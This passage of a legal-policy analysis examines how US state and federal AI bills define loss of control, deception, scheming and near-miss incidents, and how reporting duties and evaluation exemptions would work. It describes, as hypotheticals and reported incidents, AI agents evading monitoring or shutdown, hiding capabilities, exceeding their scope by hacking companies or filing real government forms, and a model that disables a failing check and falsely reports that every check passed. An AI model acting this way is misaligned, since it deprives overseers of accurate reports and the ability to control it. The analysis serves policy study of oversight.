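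Courts in negligence cases often ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable and do not require anyone to have predicted its exact course. A builder who leaves a pit uncovered can foresee that someone will fall in, and he would not escape liability just because he couldn't foresee that it would be a cyclist swerving to avoid a dog. Similarly, a developer may be unable to predict how a model will get out of a sandbox but still be able to foresee that it might.

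SB 53 strengthens this reply. The law names evasion of control as a kind of dangerous conduct, so a developer can hardly claim that evasion as such was unforeseeable. Large developers must also publish a framework that describes how they manage the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" during internal use. A company that has published such a plan could not credibly argue that this behaviour was unforeseeable.

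Whether a harm was foreseeable depends on how generally one describes its kind. If the kind is "a model does something harmful", every harm is foreseeable and the word excludes nothing, but almost no harm is foreseeable if the kind is as specific as "a model hides instructions to itself in a spreadsheet's formatting". The statute largely settles how general the description should be for the conduct it lists. A developer could still argue that a risk was foreseeable but too unlikely to be "material", and could quote the September analysis, which includes loss of control among the "more speculative" risks. That argument will weaken as more incidents become public, because each one makes the next of its kind easier to foresee.

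The list probably excludes more than the word "foreseeable" does. Suppose engineers consult a model every day, it repeatedly makes the same subtle error in their load calculations, and a stadium roof collapses on sixty people as a result. Anyone could have foreseen that a model would make mistakes. But the model built no weapon, worked under supervision and did not evade anyone's control, so the law's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover the collapse.

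The comparison with human crimes is also hard to apply to accidents. Murder generally requires an intention to kill or something close to it, and the statute does not specify what state of mind to assume for the model. An unsupervised agent might shut down a water treatment plant by mistake, and a human who made the same mistake might not be guilty of any listed crime.

Some of these disasters could still be reportable as a loss of control, since that item has no foreseeability requirement. A court could use the phrase about evading control to interpret the item without adding that requirement, because the word "foreseeable" appears separately, in the opening words of the definition of catastrophic risk.

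### Why the drafters chose this wording

The committee's analyses explain the list of conduct better than they explain the rest of the wording. The drafters followed advice from the governor's working group, which wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from older technology such as search engines. According to the committee, each listed kind of conduct would have required expert-level knowledge before frontier models existed. The committee adds that because these models need little or no human prompting, they can commit crimes, deceive users or evade control in ways that earlier technology could not.

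Other changes came from political pressure. SB 53 was already much narrower than SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed in 2024, and its drafters narrowed it again between July and September 2025. In the July version, the loss-of-control item also covered financial loss and property damage. The definition of catastrophic risk in that version referred to dangerous capabilities, or what a model could do, whereas the enacted definition refers to what a model actually does. Trade groups had asked the drafters to "eliminate vague triggers". According to the September analysis, the drafters limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm" as one of several changes meant to address the opposition's concerns.

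The drafters responded to complaints about vagueness partly by requiring harm, but they did not define loss of control. The bill's sponsors described its incidents as "tightly defined". That is reasonable for the harm element, since a death or an injury is fairly easy to establish, but not for loss of control.

The July analysis also proposed a fifth incident, triggered when a model first reached a danger threshold in its developer's own safety protocol. This trigger would have required no injury and no theory of control, and the developer would normally have known from its own tests when the model had reached the threshold. It would also have let developers choose the threshold themselves. The proposal had been dropped by September.

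The committee's discussion of the definition repeats the words "foreseeable and material" without giving a reason for them. The law's findings offer a clue, stating that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care in proportion to "the scale of the foreseeable risks". This is the language of negligence, where foreseeability limits what a careful company has to guard against. The incident list refers back to the same definition, so the limit applies there too, which the drafters may not have noticed. Another finding states that reports should help the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. A court could cite that finding as evidence that the legislature expected surprises and wanted them reported.

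## Behaviour nobody planned: definitions based on departure from design or instruction

California, New York and Illinois left loss of control undefined. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, defined it in their U.S. Senate bill of September 2025, which would require developers to take part in a federal testing programme. Under the bill, a system is in a "loss-of-control scenario" if it meets any one of seven conditions, only the last of which requires harm.

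The bill has not become law. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and Modern Action's page for campaigners, *Contact Congress about S. 2938*, still listed that as the latest action in July 2026. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who chairs one of the committee's subcommittees, had signed on as a cosponsor in March, and Chemical Facility Security News said in *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) that this might get the committee to consider the bill. In September, the two sponsors pressed congressional leaders for a vote, citing "rogue AI agent swarms" (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to introduce it again. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*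 (2026), expects support from both parties for some AI bills but considers the scope and timing of any new law uncertain under divided government.

### The seven limbs

| The AI system ... | Is harm necessary? | Is intention necessary? | Would an ordinary software fault be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| behaves contrary to its instruction or programming | No | No | Yes |
| deviates from rules | No | No | Yes |
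| alters operational rules or safety constraints without authorisation | No | No | Yes, if the fault overwrites a setting |
| operates beyond its intended scope | No | Only as a baseline: what people intended | Yes |
| pursues goals other than the intended ones | No | People's as a baseline, and the system must have a goal | Probably not |
| subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms | No | Arguably the system's | Doubtful |
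| otherwise behaves unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity" | Yes | Probably not | Yes, if the harm is great enough |

The part of the definition on instructions and programming is the widest. A scheduling assistant that books a call for 3 a.m. because it mishandled a time zone has behaved contrary to its instructions. The bill counts only instructions from "human designers or operators", and it doesn't define an operator or mention users. When an airline's chatbot ignores a passenger's request, this part may apply only if the passenger counts as an operator. Instructions from another AI system seem not to count, so an agent could ignore the agent that assigns its work without directly disobeying any human.

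The part of the definition on rules also covers standing rules on any subject. An online shop, for example, may have a rule that its assistant never promises a refund and another that it never uses exclamation marks. Breaking either rule would satisfy this part of the definition.

Altering rules or safety constraints is probably the easiest of the seven to establish. If an agent raises its own spending limit from $500 to $5,000, a log will usually record the change, and the company can check whether anyone approved it. Nobody has to work out why the agent did it. But companies often let agents edit configuration files, and whoever gave that permission may not have known that one of them contained the spending limit. It would then be unclear whether the agent was authorised to change the limit.

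Under the limb on scope, a successful use of a model can count as a loss of control. Developers sell general-purpose models partly because customers find uses for them that nobody at the company considered. Suppose a historian successfully uses a coding model to date medieval letters. The developer never intended that use, so on a literal reading the model has operated beyond its intended scope. The developer could reply that it intended the model for any lawful use. That would bring the historian's use within scope, but then almost no lawful use could meet the limb.

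For the part of the definition that concerns goals, a single wrong action is weak evidence of what an agent's goal is. Suppose a company tells an agent to raise sales, and the agent spends the advertising budget on whatever gets the most clicks. It may have been using clicks as its best guide to sales. A tester could set up a case in which more clicks bring fewer sales, and vary the products and prices. If the agent kept buying clicks throughout, the tester could reasonably describe clicks as its goal. Such tests are feasible in a testing programme, but much harder for a company with one incident and one set of logs.

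Drafters have sometimes avoided the question of what a system intends. In June 2024, the harms in California's earlier AI safety bill included conduct that would be a serious felony if a human did it "with the requisite mental state", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). Under that wording, a prosecutor would not have had to show that the model had any mental state. The Senate bill has no similar provision.

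The part of the definition about oversight and shutdown uses the word "subverts", which normally means more than "breaks". If a full disk stops the monitoring software, few people would say that the AI system had subverted it, even though the engineers are just as unable to monitor the system. This part also overlaps with the bill's separate term "scheming behavior", which covers deception of designers or operators.

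The last limb requires both unpredictable behaviour and harm to humanity. It doesn't specify a number of victims, but "humanity" suggests harm on a much larger scale than a single injury. "Unpredictable" is harder to apply. A hospital may know that a model will misread one prescription in 50,000 but not which one, so it can predict the error rate but not the individual errors. If only the rate matters, testers could take behaviour outside this limb by measuring how often it occurs. That would be perverse, and testers would presumably ignore this reading.

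The bill seems to require harm in only one part of its definition, since it joins the parts with "or" and mentions harm only in that one. A lawyer might argue that the word "otherwise" makes all the earlier parts examples of unpredictable, harmful behaviour, so that each requires harm, but this argument seems weak.

### SB 1047 and New York's first version

Two state legislatures had already passed bills with reporting duties that covered a model acting on its own. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, never took effect because the governor vetoed it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) is the RAISE Act as the legislature first passed it.

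Both bills listed a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as one kind of safety incident. The others were theft or escape of the weights, critical failure of controls, and unauthorised use, which California's bill counted only if it caused or materially enabled critical harm.

The wording about autonomous behaviour would cover a great deal on its own. A purchasing agent that runs every night on a timer acts without a new request from any user, so all its orders might qualify. Both bills therefore added a condition about the risk of "critical harm". SB 1047 defined this, broadly, as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a few listed causes, or something equally grave. The New York bill defined it as death or serious injury for at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or through a model's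 autonomous conduct that would be a crime if a human did it.

SB 1047 covered an incident that "demonstrably increases the risk" of such harm, while New York required "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk". The difference matters most in tests. Suppose an agent in a sealed sandbox switches off a simulated power station's alarms without being asked. The incident makes no real disaster more likely, so it is hard to see what risk it increased, but it is good evidence that the risk was higher than the developer thought. New York's wording fits this case better. A strict reader could still object that this wording requires the risk itself to have risen, not only the estimate of it, but the word "evidence" would then add very little.

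SB 1047 was also grammatically ambiguous. An incident had to increase the risk of a critical harm "occurring by means of" one of the listed events. This could mean that the listed event itself raises the risk, or that something else makes such an event more likely to cause a critical harm. On the second reading, an employee who switched off a safeguard might have created a reportable incident before the model did anything unusual. New York's drafters avoided the problem by writing "an incident of the following kinds".

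An earlier New York State Senate text covered the listed kinds of incident only when they gave evidence of increased risk, and did not separately list critical harm that had already happened. The version that passed added "a known incidence of critical harm".

Gluck observed that New York's requirement for demonstrable evidence set a higher bar for reporting. It also left developers with the difficult task of judging whether one odd event was evidence of a risk to 100 people. They had 72 hours to decide, starting when they knew enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. A first violation of the Act could bring a penalty of up to $10 million.

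The New York State Senate's later amendment replaced this definition with California's and dropped the item on autonomous behaviour. If a model does something nobody requested and no harm results, New York's law now requires a report only when the event falls under the item on deception.

### The baseline problem

These definitions differ in whose wishes they use as the baseline. The Senate bill uses those of designers and operators, whereas the two state bills used the user's request. Suppose the designers of a tutoring model train it to withhold an answer until a pupil has tried the question. If a pupil asks for the answer straight away and the model refuses, it does what its designers intended but not what the user requested. Unless a definition specifies whose wishes come first, the same refusal may count as both correct behaviour and a departure.

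Instructions are also incomplete. Someone who asks an agent to find the money for a flight to Rome is unlikely to add that it must not sell their car. An agent that sold the car would not contradict the request. The sale departs from the instructions only if they include what the traveller obviously meant but didn't say, and in harmful cases the unstated meaning will often be less obvious.

A system can also obey an instruction but defeat its purpose. For example, a programmer tells a coding agent to make sure that no tests fail, and the agent deletes the failing tests. A definition based on instructions may not cover this, while one based on intended goals probably will. But intentions are hard to prove, because after an accident a company can sincerely say that it intended something safer than it wrote down.

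Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report a case where this distinction matters. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests, after a "misunderstanding" with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. If the models were told to break into the systems they found, they followed their instructions, but their designers presumably did not intend them to hack real companies. The part of the Senate bill on scope would then cover the hacking more clearly than the part on instructions.

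The last difficulty is specific to trained models, whose behaviour nobody writes line by line. A developer may write down principles for a model, but no document specifies its answer to every request. The phrase "contrary to its ... programming" therefore has no obvious meaning. If "programming" means the software and weights, the model can hardly behave contrary to it, because the software and weights produce everything the model does. If it means the developer's stated wishes, the model may depart from them many times a day.

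### Five words for behaviour that surprises people

Discussions of such behaviour often treat five words as interchangeable. They can lead to different results in law.

- Behaviour is unplanned if nobody decided on it beforehand. A secretary asks an agent to book a meeting room, every room is full, and the agent books a table in the café downstairs.
- It is unintended if the people responsible did not want it. A clinic knows that its dictation model will sometimes mishear the name of a drug, and on Tuesday it does.
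- It is unforeseen if nobody responsible thought of it. A firm lets an agent tidy its shared drive, and the agent deletes old tax records that everyone had forgotten were there.
- It is unforeseeable if no reasonable person in their position could have thought of it. An agent sends a routine order, and the message sets off an undiscovered fault that unlocks the supplier's warehouse.
- It is unauthorised if nobody with the right to permit it did so. A sales manager has an agent read a rival's password-protected price list.

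The café table was unplanned but welcome, and agents are useful largely because they can do such things. A duty to report unplanned behaviour would therefore cover much of their ordinary work. The clinic foresaw its error but did not want it, so a law about unforeseen events would not cover it. The sales manager planned, intended and foresaw the intrusion, so only a definition based on authorisation covers that case, and it has to require the rival's permission as well as the manager's. The part of the Senate bill on altering rules does not specify whose authorisation is necessary.

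Drafters should probably avoid the word "unforeseen" in a reporting duty. It makes the duty depend on what particular employees had thought about, so a company that had barely considered its risks would have more to report than one that had studied them carefully.

### How tort law handles the gap

Courts have long used negligence law to deal with accidents. It is usually enough that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, as with the builder's uncovered pit. A negligence claim also needs no baseline for the agent's behaviour. Suppose a developer gives an agent access to a hospital's records without checking whether it can delete them, and the agent deletes them. The victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm, but does not have to show that the agent departed from an instruction.

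American product liability law is closer to the idea of a departure from design. It generally recognises three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, and the maker is liable however careful it was. On one common test, a product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. It has a warning defect if the maker did not adequately warn people about a foreseeable risk.

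The test for manufacturing defects is closest to the Senate bill's first limb. It works because an expert has a good baseline and can compare a cracked bottle with the drawings and with thousands of sound bottles from the same line. Models lack such a baseline because exact copies have the same weights and no drawing specifies their answers. If one copy does something harmful, the others might well do the same in the same circumstances. A claim about a model would therefore usually concern its design, including whether the developer could reasonably have trained, restricted or monitored it differently.

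The first version of New York's law borrowed some of these ideas for cases where another person used a model to cause harm. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct had to be reasonably foreseeable, and the harm had to be something the developer could have prevented or reduced through "alternative design, or security measures, or safety protocols".

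Hawley, too, has turned to tort-style tests where he wants companies to pay damages. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, he argued that AI developers should face the same product-liability standards as other manufacturers (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). "At the end of the day, they're a product," he said, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He may have insisted on the word "product" because American courts have not always treated software as one.

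He and Senator Chris Murphy then announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that developers would be liable if they failed to use reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. By this summary, liability depends on what the company knew and did, and nobody would have to prove that the agent pursued a goal of its own.

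Tort law can use broad standards because a court applies them after an injury, to one set of facts, and has months to hear experts. A developer with a 72-hour deadline has far less time to work out whether a broad standard applies.

### What the numbers would look like

Suppose that people run 10 million agent sessions a day and that one session in 10,000 contains a departure from instructions. All the figures in this example are invented. The number of qualifying events is:

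10,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 1,000 a day

That is 3,000 events in a 72-hour reporting period and 365,000 a year. Somebody also has to find them. Suppose that automatic monitoring catches every real departure but wrongly flags one ordinary session in 1,000. It will flag about 10,000 ordinary sessions a day along with the 1,000 real departures, so only about one flag in eleven will be correct. If a person needs half an hour to check each flag, checking them all will take nearly 700 people working eight hours a day.

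A severity condition makes this manageable. If one departure in 1,000 injures someone or causes a loss of more than $100,000, the count falls from 1,000 a day to one. Harmful departures are also easier to find, because the victims often complain.

But the condition also removes 999 of the 1,000 departures, and some of those may be early signs of a dangerous fault. Suppose that two of the daily departures are cases in which an agent ignores a command to stop, and that this number doubles every month. Suppose also that one such case in 1,000 is severe. In the first four months, of 30 days each, there will be 900 cases:

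30 × (2 + 4 + 8 + 16) = 900

The expected number of severe cases doesn't reach one until early in the fifth month, when agents are already ignoring 32 stop commands a day. An official who received reports only of severe cases would probably see nothing for months, and then a single report that didn't show the trend.

The risk conditions in SB 1047 and the first New York bill would reduce the number of reports in a different way. The first few ignored stop commands might be evidence of increased risk, but the fiftieth adds little if its cause and setting are the same. Developers might therefore report each new fault only once or twice, which would save a great deal of work. Officials would learn that the fault existed, but not necessarily whether it was becoming more common. A periodic total for each known fault would provide that information without a separate report for every session.

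### The case for broad wording in a testing bill

The Senate bill uses its definition mainly in tests, where the numbers are very different. The programme would collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", a term that includes loss-of-control scenarios and attempts to bring them about. If testers ran 10,000 sessions at the invented rates above, they should expect one departure, with about a 37 per cent chance of seeing none. Severe departures would occur only once in 10 million sessions, so a definition limited to them would leave testers with almost nothing to count. To learn how models go wrong, testers need a definition that covers small failures.

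The penalties do not depend on the definition either, since they would apply to developers that fail to cooperate with the programme, regardless of what their models do in tests. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), an analysis by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, supports the bill as a way to build understanding before the government acts. It notes as a shortcoming that the bill requires no disclosure before training or internal use. Some of the most important departures from design or instruction could happen at those stages, before the programme has any information about the model.

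The obvious objection is that the definition covers nearly everything. Testers who run enough sessions will find a loss-of-control scenario in every advanced model, so Congress will learn little from the overall likelihood about which models are dangerous. A model that often breaks a rule about exclamation marks would score worse than one that occasionally disables its own monitoring. For the figures to be useful, testers would have to report each part of the definition separately and grade the results by severity, which the bill does not stop them from doing.

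The legislation requires the programme to develop options for Congress, "including potential nationalization", in case artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise. It does not give the Energy Department the power to nationalise the technology, although Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) claims the department could do so if it judged adverse scenarios probable enough.

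The definition is more likely to cause problems in later laws. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy would have to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress, including standards and licensing requirements that draw on the test results. It would be natural to reuse the definition the testers had worked with. If a licence then required that a system produce no loss-of-control scenarios, a developer could lose its licence because of the exclamation marks.

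## Deception, evasion and near misses as triggers

A severity condition keeps the number of reports manageable, but it can let a growing fault go unreported until somebody gets hurt. Some drafters have therefore defined reportable events by what an AI system tried to do, whether or not it did any damage. California's SB 53 does this for deception, and the Senate's evaluation bill does it for "scheming behavior". A House bill of June 2026 covers a longer list of attempts, capabilities and near misses. All three depend on words such as "deceive" and "attempt", which normally describe people.

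### California's deception item

Of the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53, only deception of the developer is reportable before anyone has suffered harm. The State of California set five conditions, and an event has to meet all of them:

- The model uses "deceptive techniques".
- It uses them against the frontier developer.
- It does so to subvert that developer's controls or monitoring.
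- This happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.
- The way it happens demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

None of the following events would be reportable under this item. An agent that floods the developer's logging server with requests until the server crashes has defeated the monitoring without deceiving anyone. The wholesaler's agent, which falsely replied that it had stopped ordering, deceived a customer rather than the developer. A model that gives its developer's staff a false explanation of how it solved an equation has deceived them, but not necessarily about anything they use to control it.

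The law doesn't define "deceptive techniques" or "controls or monitoring", and it leaves unclear whether the deception must succeed. The more natural reading is that "to subvert" describes the purpose of the techniques, so a model's failed attempt to subvert monitoring would count. This reading also suits a reporting law better, because a failed attempt is still a warning. But a developer could argue that a technique that fooled nobody demonstrated no increased risk.

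The condition about risk probably excludes more cases than any other. The law's definition of catastrophic risk lists evading the developer's control as one kind of conduct, so a model that deceives its monitors roughly fits that part of the definition. But the developer still has to decide whether one deception shows that a disaster with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage has become materially more likely. Two honest engineers could read the same log and disagree, and the law gives no way to decide between them.

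### "Scheming behavior" in the Senate bill

The U.S. Senate bill defines scheming behavior as behaviour by an AI system "to deceive human designers or operators", such as hiding "its true capabilities and objectives" or attempting to subvert oversight or shutdown mechanisms. The definition sets no condition about risk, and deceiving an operator is enough, so the wholesaler's agent might qualify. It also has no exception for evaluations, which makes sense because the bill's testers are supposed to look for this behaviour.

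Both examples are harder to apply than they look. A model that does badly on a chemistry test may be hiding what it can do, or the testers may have worded the questions poorly. "True objectives" assumes that the system has an objective other than the one it displays, which is often the very thing in dispute. And an agent that shuts down its monitoring software in plain view has subverted oversight, but it is hard to say whom it deceived. Since the bill offers subversion only as a way of deceiving, a strict reader might leave this agent out. (The bill's separate definition of a loss-of-control scenario would cover it.)

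The "adverse AI incidents" that the testers would measure include attempts to cause such incidents. One of these incidents is scheming behavior, which already includes attempts to subvert oversight. The testers would therefore have to count attempts to attempt to subvert oversight, and it is not obvious how they would recognize one in a log.

### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the U.S. Congress' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in June 2026. He described it as an early-warning mechanism, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026), and believed that a bill limited to reporting could win support from both parties more easily than a larger package. The Commerce Department would decide which models the bill covers by looking at their capabilities, whereas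 SB 53 looks at the computing power used in training. Developers of those models would have to report:

- behaviour "expressing that the model is attempting" to evade oversight, deceive evaluators or operators, get around safeguards, resist shutdown or modification, gain unauthorised access, or otherwise undermine reliable human control;
- theft of model weights, attempted theft with a credible prospect of success, or behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to copy weights out by itself;
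- capabilities that could materially help someone carry out serious cyberattacks, or build or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- evidence that a model, "when unprompted", can materially speed up or automate AI research, if the developer knows or reasonably believes that this could have serious implications for national security or public safety;
- cases in which one of these incidents or harms was reasonably likely and only luck prevented it;
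- anything else related to serious harm to national security or public safety that the Secretary of Commerce adds by rulemaking.

The item on evasion has no minimum severity. An agent that tries a colleague's old password after its own login fails has attempted to gain unauthorised access, and its developer would have to report it. In the invented example of 10 million agent sessions a day, 1,000 contained a departure from instructions. If one in ten of those involved an attempt to get around a safeguard, there would be 700 reportable attempts a week. The bill directs the Secretary to minimise "unnecessary ambiguity" and "undue reporting burden" in the regulations, so the department might let developers report minor attempts in batches, although the bill does not provide for that.

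The items on capabilities have a different problem. A developer has to report within seven days of the date on which it "knows, or reasonably believes" that reportable activity has occurred, but a capability does not occur on a particular day. The deadline is presumably seven days after the developer comes to believe, from test results, that the model has the capability.

The words "when unprompted" could make the item on AI research much narrower than it seems. If engineers ask a model to design its successor, they have prompted it, however well it does the job. Read literally, the item covers a model that starts doing AI research on its own, but not models that a company assigns to do it all day.

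The rulemaking item is a catch-all clause, but it applies only to future events. If a new kind of event happens in March and the Secretary adds it to the list in September, nobody had a duty under this item to report the March event.

The "reasonably believes" standard is also weaker than it may appear. In New York, facts that would support a reasonable belief are enough to start the clock, whereas under the Moran bill the developer arguably has to hold the belief. Neither standard helps much when the developer hasn't noticed anything. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Even if the Moran bill had been law and had covered the tip, its seven days would not have started before late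 September.

The Secretary would have to require faster reports when there is an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. A developer could send an incomplete report and add to it later, which makes the seven-day deadline more realistic. The maximum penalty is $2 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate offence.

The bill has made little progress. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) records its referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June, the day it was introduced. In late August, PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act* still listed it as introduced, with two Democratic cosponsors who had joined that month. The FRONTIER Act, which has its own reporting duty, went to the same committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Representative Jay Obernolte hoped for a hearing on it in November and thought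 a combined AI package could reach a floor vote in December. Moran's reporting duty may be more likely to pass in such a package than as a separate bill. Like the Senate bill, Moran's bill will lapse in early January 2027 if Congress doesn't pass it.

### What "deceive" and "attempt" could mean for a model

Deception usually means intentionally causing someone to believe something false. A criminal attempt generally requires an intention to commit the crime and a substantial step towards it. Juries infer intention from motive, conduct and testimony. An investigator can ask a model why it did something, but the answer comes from the system under investigation, so it isn't independent evidence of intention.

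A law could still define deception by intention, so that a false signal counts only if the model produced it in order to mislead. The best evidence would be the reasoning that many models write out before they act. If that text includes a plan to keep the reviewer from seeing a failed test, most people would accept it as evidence of deception. But the written reasoning may not match the process that produced the action, and most logs contain no such plan. If a developer trained its model not to write such plans, the model might stop writing them but behave the same way. Researchers can also examine the activity inside the network, but this is unlikely to give a conclusive answer within seven days.

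A test of effect depends on whether the behaviour misled the monitor. An investigator applies it by comparing what the monitor recorded with what happened, which often takes an afternoon. The test also covers innocent mistakes, such as an agent reporting a file as saved when the disk was full, and it misses deception that failed because the monitor was good. A drafter could partly fix the second problem by covering signals that would have misled an ordinary monitor, though people would then argue about what counts as ordinary.

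The third possibility is to test whether the behaviour reliably hides itself, which doesn't require deciding whether the model intends anything. A stick insect deceives birds without thinking about them. It looks like a twig because insects that looked like twigs survived. Similarly, if a model scores better when its errors go unnoticed, training may strengthen whatever keeps them unnoticed.

The evidence for function comes from repeated trials. Suppose a developer gives an agent 200 coding tasks that it cannot finish. In half of them, the developer tells the agent that a reviewer will read its summary and stop the job if it has failed. In the other half, the developer tells it that nobody will act on the summary. If the agent falsely claims success 40 times with a reviewer and only 3 times without one, the false claims appear mostly when they would hide failure from someone who would act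 on it. The gap of 37 percentage points is about seven times its standard error (a measure of how much such a gap varies by chance), so luck is not a plausible explanation. Counts of 20 and 19 would instead suggest that the agent is bad at judging its own work.

These trials are harder to run for rare behaviour. If an agent hides an error in one session in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 sessions for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Restarting the agent many times from just before the original false report helps, but the developer can do this only if it saved the model and its environment. Voluntary federal guidance from October 2026 recommends keeping this material to the extent an investigation needs it, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

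None of the three texts clearly sets out which test applies. SB 53's "deceptive techniques" fits a test of function quite well, since one can identify a technique by how it works. The Senate's "true objectives" suggests a test of intention. The Moran bill's "behavior expressing that the model is attempting" also seems to refer to intention, but arguably requires only outward signs of it. Effect is probably the best trigger for a first report because a developer can check it before the deadline. The developer could then cover the trials on function in a supplementary report, which the Moran bill already provides for.

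The October guidance, from NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, mostly avoids referring to mental states. It defines a "control incident" as significant "uninstructed" action by one or more agents that compromises the limits or oversight the operator imposed. Those limits can be implicit. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it, so the definition excludes cases where an agent follows commands that a hacker hid in a web page. An investigator has to find out where an instruction came from, which is usually easier than finding out what a model was trying to do.

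In another Anthropic incident that Hoefer describes, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a U.S. government form during a test. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026, and the department processed none of them. Nothing in this account suggests that the model deceived its developer, so SB 53's deception item would not apply. The Moran bill's item would apply only if submitting a public form counts as unauthorised access or as undermining human control, which seems a strained reading. Hoefer thinks the case looks a lot like a control incident under the guidance, however, and that seems right.

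### Exceptions for evaluations

Developers test whether a model will deceive them by setting up situations in which deception would help it achieve a goal. Suppose a team runs 5,000 of these tests and the model lies in 300. Without an exception for tests, the team might have to file 300 reports with the government. A competitor that ran no such tests would have none to file, and its lawyers would probably advise against running any.

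SB 53 solves this by excluding anything in the context of "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Even if a model deceives its monitors in nine out of ten staged situations, the developer has no duty to file an incident report. Officials may still learn of the result from the developer's risk summaries. A large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments when it deploys a new frontier model, and must regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of risks from internal use. But the developer writes these summaries, and they may arrive months after the test.

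The U.S. Congress bill has a narrower exception. It applies only if an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour was the only thing that elicited it, the model is not in production deployment, and the behaviour is not "indicative of analogous behavior in deployment". Because of the last condition, alarming evaluation results can still be reportable.

This last condition gives developers an incentive to test badly. If a test resembles real use, as good evaluators intend, the result is indicative of behaviour in deployment and the developer has to report it. The exception covers results from crude, implausible scenarios, so a developer could report less by using those instead. It could also argue that any particular result came from the artificial setting, and officials would find that hard to disprove without running their own tests.

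The exception applies only to the item on evasion. The items on weapons and cyberattacks have none, although a developer normally discovers such capabilities by testing for them. A developer that avoids those tests is less likely to form a reportable belief. The item on weights is ambiguous about tests. It covers behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to copy weights out, or to help transfer them, "outside of a testing environment". This could mean that the weights would end up outside the test or that the behaviour has to happen outside it. If a model in a sandbox tries to send its weights to an outside server, the developer has to report it under the first meaning but not the second.

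### An error hidden in a coding test

Before releasing a new model, a developer tests its coding by giving it 400 bugs to fix. One of the model's fixes breaks the program's date handling. The model edits the list of automatic checks so that the failing check no longer runs, and states in its summary that every check passed. The scoring software accepts the result. An engineer discovers the edit a week later while looking for something else.

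Neither exception applies, because the developer designed the test to measure programming. Under SB 53, the behaviour misled the developer, so it probably involved deceptive techniques if these are judged by their effect. Whether scoring software counts as "controls or monitoring" is less certain, though the case for including it is stronger if the developer uses the scores to decide whether a model is safe to release. The event probably still isn't reportable, because a hidden fault in date handling does not show that a catastrophe has become materially more likely. It could become reportable if the engineer found the same trick in the logs of the software that monitors for security breaches.

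Under the Moran bill, the developer probably has to report within seven days of the engineer's discovery. The model's behaviour looks like an attempt to deceive evaluators, and the bill doesn't ask how serious the deception was. Small changes to the case alter the answers:

| Where the model hides the error | SB 53 | Moran bill |
|---|---|---|
| Coding test run by the developer | Probably not reportable, because the risk is too small | Probably reportable |
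| Coding test run by an independent laboratory | Probably not reportable, because the laboratory isn't the developer and the risk is too small | Probably reportable |
| Deception test in an artificial setting | Exempt | Exempt, if the result indicates nothing about deployment |
| Deception test in a realistic setting | Exempt | Probably reportable |

The table also shows how a developer could exploit the exceptions. The developer could state in every test plan, even for programming tests, that one purpose is to bring out deception. A court might reject that statement if it had no effect on how the test was built. But the developer could make it true by adding a few situations that tempt the model to deceive, and SB 53 would then exempt much of what the developer found. The same change would not settle the argument about deployment under the Moran bill.

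A better exception would probably depend on whether the result was surprising. Testers who measure deception and find about as much as in the previous model have learned little that an official needs to know within days. If they find ten times as much, or find deception while testing for something else, a report would be useful. Such an exception would require developers to record their expectations before testing, which careful testers sometimes do already.

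### Near misses

Many failed deceptions are near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, along with events that caused harm. Hoefer argues for reporting near misses because they can show what repeatedly comes close to failing, while an accident shows what failed once. He notes that GovAI, a think tank, also recommends including them in AI reporting rules.

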